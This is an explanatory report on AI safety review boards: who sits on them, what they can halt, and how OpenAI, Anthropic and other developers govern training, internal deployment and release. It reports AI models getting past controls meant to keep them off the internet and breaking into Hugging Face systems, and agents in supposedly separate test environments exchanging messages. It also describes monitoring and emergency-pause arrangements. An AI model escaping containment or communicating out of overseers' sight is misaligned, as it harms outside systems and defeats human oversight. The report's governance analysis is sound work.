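# Review boards for AI safety decisions: who sits on them, what they can halt, and how outside auditors check them

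## What is a safety review board, and which decisions come before it?

A safety review board is a group of people who examine a decision about a powerful AI model and can advise on it, approve it or stop it. Several frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, have set up such bodies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of its nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Some of these are not boards in the ordinary sense, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is a single employee. Each has a role in the decisions that take a model from training to public release.

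Safety review boards' powers come largely from company policy, which companies can and do rewrite. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### From training run to release

A large language model starts with a training run, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. To start the run, someone has to commit the money and judge that the company can protect the weights from theft and keep the model contained.

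In the later part of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software scores the results. At this stage the model already writes and runs code. In a November 2026 paper, OpenAI gave its reasons for strict controls at this stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models have not finished their safety training, nobody checks each action, and researchers sometimes run larger set-ups than the public can use, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

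Engineers save copies of the model as it trains, known as checkpoints, and test them for dangerous abilities. Each round of tests ends in a decision to carry on, change something or stop. How often they test depends on the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report quotes Microsoft's plan to assess models during pre-training (the first, longest phase), when pre-training ends, and before deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life.

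Testing needs its own decision because tests can go wrong. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of the model inside the company, whether or not it ever goes on sale. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can access the internet, staff Slack messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards internal deployment as a large change in risk and tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) beforehand. Outsiders may learn of the deployment late or not at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses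 significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. Employees may have been using the model for some time by then.

Most people associate AI safety review with the decision to release a model. That decision also involves the most paperwork, including published test results and, for OpenAI's most capable models, tests by outside organisations. A company can still restrict or withdraw a model after release, and a major update requires a new release decision.

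OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from internal use to public release. Because these reviews take place between stages, neither coincides with a discovery made in the middle of training.

Developers write safety frameworks to settle in advance what should happen after such a discovery. These published documents set out which abilities would be dangerous, what safeguards each calls for and who decides. The dangerous levels of ability are called capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, has two for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can find unknown flaws in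 many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces laws in California, New York and the EU back to documents of this type.

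### The research boards behind the name

The name "review board" comes from research on human subjects. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most human-subjects research that a federal department conducts, funds or regulates. The rules, known as the Common Rule, are in title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Training a language model is not in itself research on human subjects, so AI companies generally do not need IRB approval for it. However, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggested in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a company's ethics board could act as an IRB for safety and ethics in general when it reviews model releases. DeepMind already had an Institutional Review Committee, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures.

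The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, according to the version reproduced in the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one mainly non-scientific concerns. At least one must have no other tie to the institution and no close relative with a tie to it. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. For a full meeting, a majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a guide from UAMS, an Arkansas medical university, notes that a meeting can go ahead without the chair but not without a non-scientist.

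An IRB can approve a study, require changes to it or disapprove it. If it disapproves a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. It can suspend or terminate its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, and it must promptly report this to the institution and the federal department concerned. eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the government's online text, still included the power to suspend or terminate approval, in the same words, in June 2026.

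The provision that gives the board the most power is that university or hospital officials may not approve a study that the IRB has not approved. They may still reject one that it has approved.

AI companies' review bodies resemble IRBs in some ways. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find a model's safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, which resembles an IRB's demand for changes. Anthropic reassesses the danger its models pose and its reasons for proceeding in a written risk report every three to six months. Its conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers of those reports are stricter than the Common Rule's in some respects. A reviewing organisation may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company.

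Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has the one-way override. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, and both of Anthropic's deciders work for the company. Outsiders serve instead on the board or the trust, where they usually see a decision later than an IRB's unaffiliated member would.

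The IRB's design would need to change before it suited AI companies, though. Under the Common Rule, IRBs are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. For an AI model, those effects (what strangers do with it, what later systems it helps to build) are most of the worry.

### Three distinctions

Advising, approving and stopping are different powers, though people often call them all "oversight". An adviser's opinion has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. Work that needs a body's approval can't go ahead until the body gives it. If a body can only stop work, the work continues until the members learn of a problem and agree to act, so their power depends on what they know. An institutional review board (IRB) can both approve and stop work. According to Schuett and colleagues, whether a company body can make binding decisions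 depends mostly on its legal form. An outside board can have a contract with the company, but the company faces at most liability for damages if it breaks the contract. A board of employees has to rely on good relations with management. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of one ethics board with binding powers in practice, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts.

Halting a release also differs from halting development. A company that halts a release keeps the model from customers but may go on training it, testing it and using it internally. Halting development means stopping the training itself, which leaves chips idle and loses time against competitors. The argument for being able to halt development is that an unreleased model can still do harm, because someone may steal its weights or it may misbehave during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July. In December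 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six policies had both. Those of Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, those of Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere's covered neither.

One of those six has since changed its position. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has held that it cannot make this promise without considering what competitors do, because if it paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. It still commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In notes on its April revision, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.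 A review board could not enforce that statement, because it does not commit the company to pausing.

Last, some bodies are standing committees and others handle emergencies. A standing committee meets on a schedule and has time to read. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, gives eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and at least two days' notice of remote ones, except in an imminent emergency. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an emergency process that is too fast for a committee of part-time directors. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

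Universities have the same problem on a smaller scale. Marywood University's *Suspension or Termination* policy lets the provost or assistant provost suspend research in urgent situations without waiting for the IRB. Resuming research can take longer. Under *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), a policy at UTHealth, a Texas health university, a request to resume a study suspended over risk goes to the next full IRB meeting. The IRB may then reinstate the study, reinstate it with conditions or continue the suspension. For AI models, the equivalent step is restart approval, the decision that halted work may resume.

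### An invented case: trouble halfway through training

Suppose a developer is halfway through a reinforcement-learning run and has not set a release date. Its testers find that the latest checkpoint can break into a well-defended practice network without human help. This ability is at the top threshold of the company's framework.

A review board's powers determine whether it can stop a training run when a problem appears. If the board only advises, it can send the chief executive a memo, but training continues while the executive reads it. A board that must approve each move to a new stage cannot stop the run either, because it approved the run at the start and its next vote comes before internal deployment. A board with the power to stop work can halt the run at once, provided someone tells its members about the problem.

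A power to block releases doesn't help if a model shows dangerous capabilities during training on a Friday night, because there is no release to block and the model will be more capable by Monday. A power over development does apply, but the board has to specify what it covers. Ending the training run leaves the dangerous checkpoint on the company's servers, where testers may still be running it with access to tools. In practice, the engineer on call probably pauses everything, and the standing committee meets the following week to decide what evidence is needed to restart the work.

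Something close to this happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework's guideline for that level was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only some of its work. By August 18 it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting, while others that met the new security standard went ahead. OpenAI cited both the July break-in and the Astra results as reasons for the slowdown, so it can't be attributed to the threshold alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The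 August 18 account does not identify the person or committee that ordered the pauses.

### The layers of review

Starting with the people closest to the model and working outwards, the layers are:

1. Operating team: runs the training and the tests, sees the alarms first and can pause a job within minutes.
2. Internal advisory group: weighs the test results against the framework and recommends safeguards.
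3. Chief executive: decides whether to go on, sometimes jointly with a responsible officer.
4. Board committee or trust: oversees the executives, usually after they have decided, and in some cases can block a release or must give its approval.
5. External auditor: checks the company's claims using non-public information and reports on them, with no power to halt anything unless a contract or a law grants it.
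6. Government: sets legal duties, receives reports and can penalise a company that breaks the rules.

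## Who decides inside the company before a board is asked?

Executives make most decisions about whether to go ahead with an AI model, and their own staff prepare the evidence. The board often learns of the decision afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this process in detail. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have published less.

### One decision at OpenAI, step by step

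OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only employees will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. In unclear cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would look for a way around refusals. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

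The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model, outside testers or laboratory studies. In reaching its conclusion, the SAG considers how good the tests were as well as the scores.

If the SAG decides that a model has reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Staff describe these in a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.

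The SAG now recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited release. Its recommendations are meant to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It also considers comparable models from other companies. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

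OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate ("OpenAI Leadership" in the framework), who can reject it or decide without waiting for it. The framework states that the SAG cannot "filibuster" a decision.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who kept recommending delay could lose the seat within a year. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility could discourage members from recommending delay.

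The Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI has not committed to telling the public when leadership overrules the group, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens.

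It has also become harder to tell who prepares the evidence. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, created a dedicated Preparedness team alongside the SAG, according to the summary of *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Two years later, the company was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

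In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. Someone still has to combine their findings, because a model's hacking ability may be more worrying if the model can also do AI research. On OpenAI's account, Jain could do this, or the SAG could when it reads the reports.

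### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. Some of the campaign's four criticisms are stronger than others.

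The campaign is right about the text on stopping development. OpenAI's newer framework has a "Tier 3" for cyber offence that repeats the older framework's Critical definition almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. It allows a model to be "approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. A reader could infer that development stops if the risk is unacceptable, but the framework explicitly bans only deployment.

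OpenAI could comply with either document without using any outside testers for a given model. Under the newer one, it "may" seek outside input. Under the older one, it "will" work with outside testers, but only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only when such testing is available and feasible.

The SAG's role is less definite in the newer framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm), judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses the safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions the SAG's recommendations as one input to the written case for accepting a risk, but does not assign the SAG those tasks. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the SAG's duties.

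The two frameworks' coverage differs most for internal deployment. The older framework covers unreleased models at the Critical level. The newer one applies to publicly released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A model that employees use for months before release could therefore fall largely outside the newer framework.

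The newer framework is broader in other respects. It adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, and it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also commits to publishing material changes to the newer framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

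When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) stated that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Its conduct that summer partly supports this, since it assessed its Astra model against the older framework's Critical threshold and paused some of the work. However, Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. If the stricter promises appear only in the older one, they are harder to enforce.

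The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. The SAG therefore had no written standard for Critical safeguards by which to judge Astra's, and Not For Private Gain described the company's measures as "improvised at the moment of need". On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

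OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by early December. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* of November 17, 2026, still uses the risk categories and the High and Critical levels from April 2025.

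### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's written procedure centres on a risk report, as set out in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

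Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each new model, so many decisions fall between reports. The RSO's duties include approving development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic starts using a significantly riskier model internally between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. In the same report, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment.

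Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could in principle stop a decision by withholding approval, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But the governance rules in Anthropic's policy don't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also isn't necessarily detached from the business. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

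The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic partly addresses this concentration of power by letting employees report violations to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and by requiring that reports about the RSO's own conduct reach at least one board member.

Anthropic's decision-makers have to give their overseers more information than OpenAI's do. After approving a risk report, they promptly send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback, including staff criticisms. The board also receives a quarterly update on alleged violations and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

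The companies also differ on who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, as it does for models, but the board can reverse the decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The procedures of the other four companies come from documents they published in 2025, and they may have revised them since.

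Google DeepMind relies on committees. When a model reaches one of the capability thresholds in the company's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. Google also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

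The February 2025 version gave examples of the bodies involved, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A committee spreads the decision among several people, but these committees' leaders were still part of management.

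Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision to unnamed senior decision-makers, who review assessments by internal and external researchers. Meta keeps a model inside the company if they judge it high-risk, until safeguards reduce the risk, and stops development if they judge the risk critical. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of shareholder votes, so its directors would find it hard to block a release he wanted.

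At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (OpenAI has a document of the same name), they receive test results from before and after the safeguards were added, and a recommendation that must include an argument that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. These executives run a governance programme rather than the whole company, so they may be under less direct commercial pressure than a chief executive, although they still work for one.

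xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies on "risk owners", employees who are each responsible for reducing particular risks. The company may shut a system down temporarily if it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm. The document is much vaguer than OpenAI's about who makes the final decision to release a model.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls this the Three Lines Model. Operating teams run the business and deal with risks as they arise. Risk specialists set the methods, monitor the operating teams and challenge their judgements. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board, usually to its audit committee, so that the chief executive can't suppress what they find.

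In the OpenAI example, an internal auditor would check that the testers used the version that rarely refuses, that the SAG saw all the results, and that engineers switched on every safeguard in the report before launch. The auditor would not test the model's hacking ability again.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett, one of the researchers behind the proposal for AI ethics boards, argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

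Microsoft shows the clearest signs of having all three groups. Its framework puts frontier AI decisions under independent internal audit and board oversight. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also have internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do, but it is less clear whether those auditors examine decisions about frontier models or mostly deal with finance and general compliance.

Anthropic has operating teams and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Internal auditors in the usual sense report to the board, but the policy does not require the internal reviewers to do so.

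Such reviews can find lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may have been sensible, but an auditor reporting to the board could have asked whether the company should change a deadline so soon after missing it.

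At OpenAI, the safety staff and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) act as risk specialists, although some of the SAG's members may run the work it reviews. The Preparedness Framework requires outside audits of security controls, and reports on those controls go to leadership. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Neither framework mentions internal auditors who check the SAG's work and report to that committee.

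xAI's risk owners are closest to the operating teams, and its framework gives little sign of the other two groups. Companies that follow the EU's code may have to fill such gaps. A template framework that METR (2025) based on the code includes a section on defining responsibility for risk and providing the resources to manage it.

### The chief executive's conflict of interest

The main weakness of all these arrangements is that the person who decides is usually also responsible for the company's commercial success. A delay has immediate costs that the chief executive has to explain to investors. The harm from a release is uncertain, and much of it would fall on people outside the company. Safeguards also cost money, and the same executive decides both how much to spend on them and whether the risk is acceptable. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring increased its computing needs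 by about 20%.

A chief executive with a conflict of interest may still choose to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). An executive with clear authority can order such a pause without first winning a committee vote.

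Speed is one of three arguments for leaving decisions with management. It is a good reason to let the chief executive stop work alone, because a dangerous model may do harm while a committee arranges a meeting. The argument is weaker for approving a release alone, since a release can usually wait a few days for a second person's agreement and the main drawback of waiting is commercial.

Managers also know more than directors about the model and the safeguards, but the people who know most are often well below the chief executive. Leaving the decision with management helps only if their warnings reach the managers who decide. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI employees noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and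 advised that stopping it "was not required". In July, agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

The last argument for a single decision-maker is that if one named person accepts the risk, nobody can later blame a committee. This is an advantage over Meta's unnamed decision-makers, but it depends on someone outside management learning what advice the person received and whether they followed it. Anthropic's rule that the board sees the staff's criticisms partly meets this condition. OpenAI could easily do something similar by sending its Safety and Security Committee every SAG recommendation that leadership rejects. Neither measure would slow down an emergency halt.

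| Company and document | Who prepares the evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override, and what they learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Testing and safety staff | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | The board can reverse decisions; its safety committee can require reports |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Internal subject experts | Internal reviewers comment, usually with outsiders | Chief executive and RSO | Board and trust receive the decision, risk report and internal feedback; both must approve in some cases |
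| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | No separate adviser specified | A corporate governance body | Alphabet's board, through its ordinary powers |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Internal and external researchers | Expert reviewers | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Meta's board, though Zuckerberg controls most votes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Staff, in a written recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Board oversight and internal audit |
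| xAI/SpaceX, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Risk owners | Unclear | Unclear | SpaceX's board, through its ordinary powers |

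## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a model?

OpenAI's directors can overrule the chief executive on a model, and they can also replace him. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned five days later.

In November 2023, a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI outright. Investors had no votes on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also had shares to sell in a planned deal that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman soon returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and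 later joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The dispute wasn't about a particular model. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that the old board had acted within its discretion. No court overturned the decision. The directors backed down because the staff and the largest investor could have taken most of the company's value elsewhere.

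Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that since November 2023, at the latest, OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company despite the nonprofit's formal control. That may go too far. A board that lost a badly explained fight over a popular chief executive could still hold back a product for three weeks, since few engineers would resign over a short delay. A long halt to a valuable model, against the chief executive's wishes, would be much more like the board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023. There is no public record of the board or the committee attempting one.

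### From adviser to overseer

OpenAI's board created the SSC on May 28, 2024, soon after the company began training a new frontier model. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. OpenAI (2024) announced that the other directors on it were D'Angelo, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so at this stage the chief executive and his staff were largely advising on their own work.

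Two outsiders joined the committee that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, while Altman was still a member.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published in September, described the committee as an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees no longer had seats. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

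However, the committee held the authority to delay launches "along with the full board", and it was unclear whether its four members could delay a launch that the other directors wanted. OpenAI also promised a new framework for launches, which the committee would approve. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 leaves launch decisions to management rather than the committee.

### What the attorneys general obtained

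In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the PBC's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI.

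*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists terms very similar to California's and calls the committee "a critical decision maker". A memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with the nonprofit on October 27 gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI can rewrite its safety frameworks at any time, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end the memorandum, and disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

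Six of its paragraphs determine how much the committee can do.

When the PBC's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The rule protects a director who votes for an expensive delay, because shareholders can't complain that the director neglected profit. It does less to restrain a director who wants to release a model. That director can argue that an early release serves the mission, perhaps because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead, and outsiders can't tell whether that was the real reason.

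The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security". Not For Private Gain, for example, has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, objects that OpenAI dropped "safety" from its mission statement. That change probably matters less than it sounds, since paragraph 3 of the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

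The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract between the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation (PBC) is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If "approval" has its ordinary meaning, the PBC can't go ahead until the committee agrees. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The attorney general should have the contract, because OpenAI promised to supply it promptly, along with any material amendments.

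If the PBC broke the contract, the nonprofit would have to enforce it, which could be awkward because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the PBC. The paragraph names Kolter as the first chair under the new structure and lets him attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and anything extra they get on safety and security. He can therefore hear the commercial case for a launch without being one of the directors responsible for the business. He has no vote at those meetings, though, and he depends on what managers tell the directors, so paragraph 10 does not help him learn of a problem that staff keep to themselves. The paragraph covers only the chair, and committee members D'Angelo,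 Nakasone and Seligman sit on both boards.

The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would otherwise block a release. This is its clearest power, and it is useful because people disagree about what the thresholds mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. The committee could have required the safeguards under either reading, but whether it considered doing so is not public.

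The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The provision doesn't require the attorney general's consent. It also sets no notice period, whereas moving a headquarters out of California requires 21 days' notice.

Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other support it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could probably get ten engineers to repeat a safety test if the nonprofit's board backed the request. But someone would have to make that request, and the paragraph mentions neither the committee nor independent staff. Engineers lent by the PBC would still depend on it for their careers.

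Paragraph 14 required at least one more director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. That director did not have to join the committee, and the two of them could not outvote nine directors.

### Does the approval right cover training?

The memorandum describes the committee's job as overseeing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Training is development, and internal use surely counts as either development or deployment, so the committee can examine how OpenAI trains and uses models it hasn't released.

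It is much less certain whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval for that work. Paragraph 9 describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the public descriptions of that practice concern launches. OpenAI's 2024 update mentions briefings on major releases and the authority to delay one. Kolter similarly told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). Paragraph 11 also goes no further than releases, and its phrase "up to and including" normally introduces the most severe measure available.

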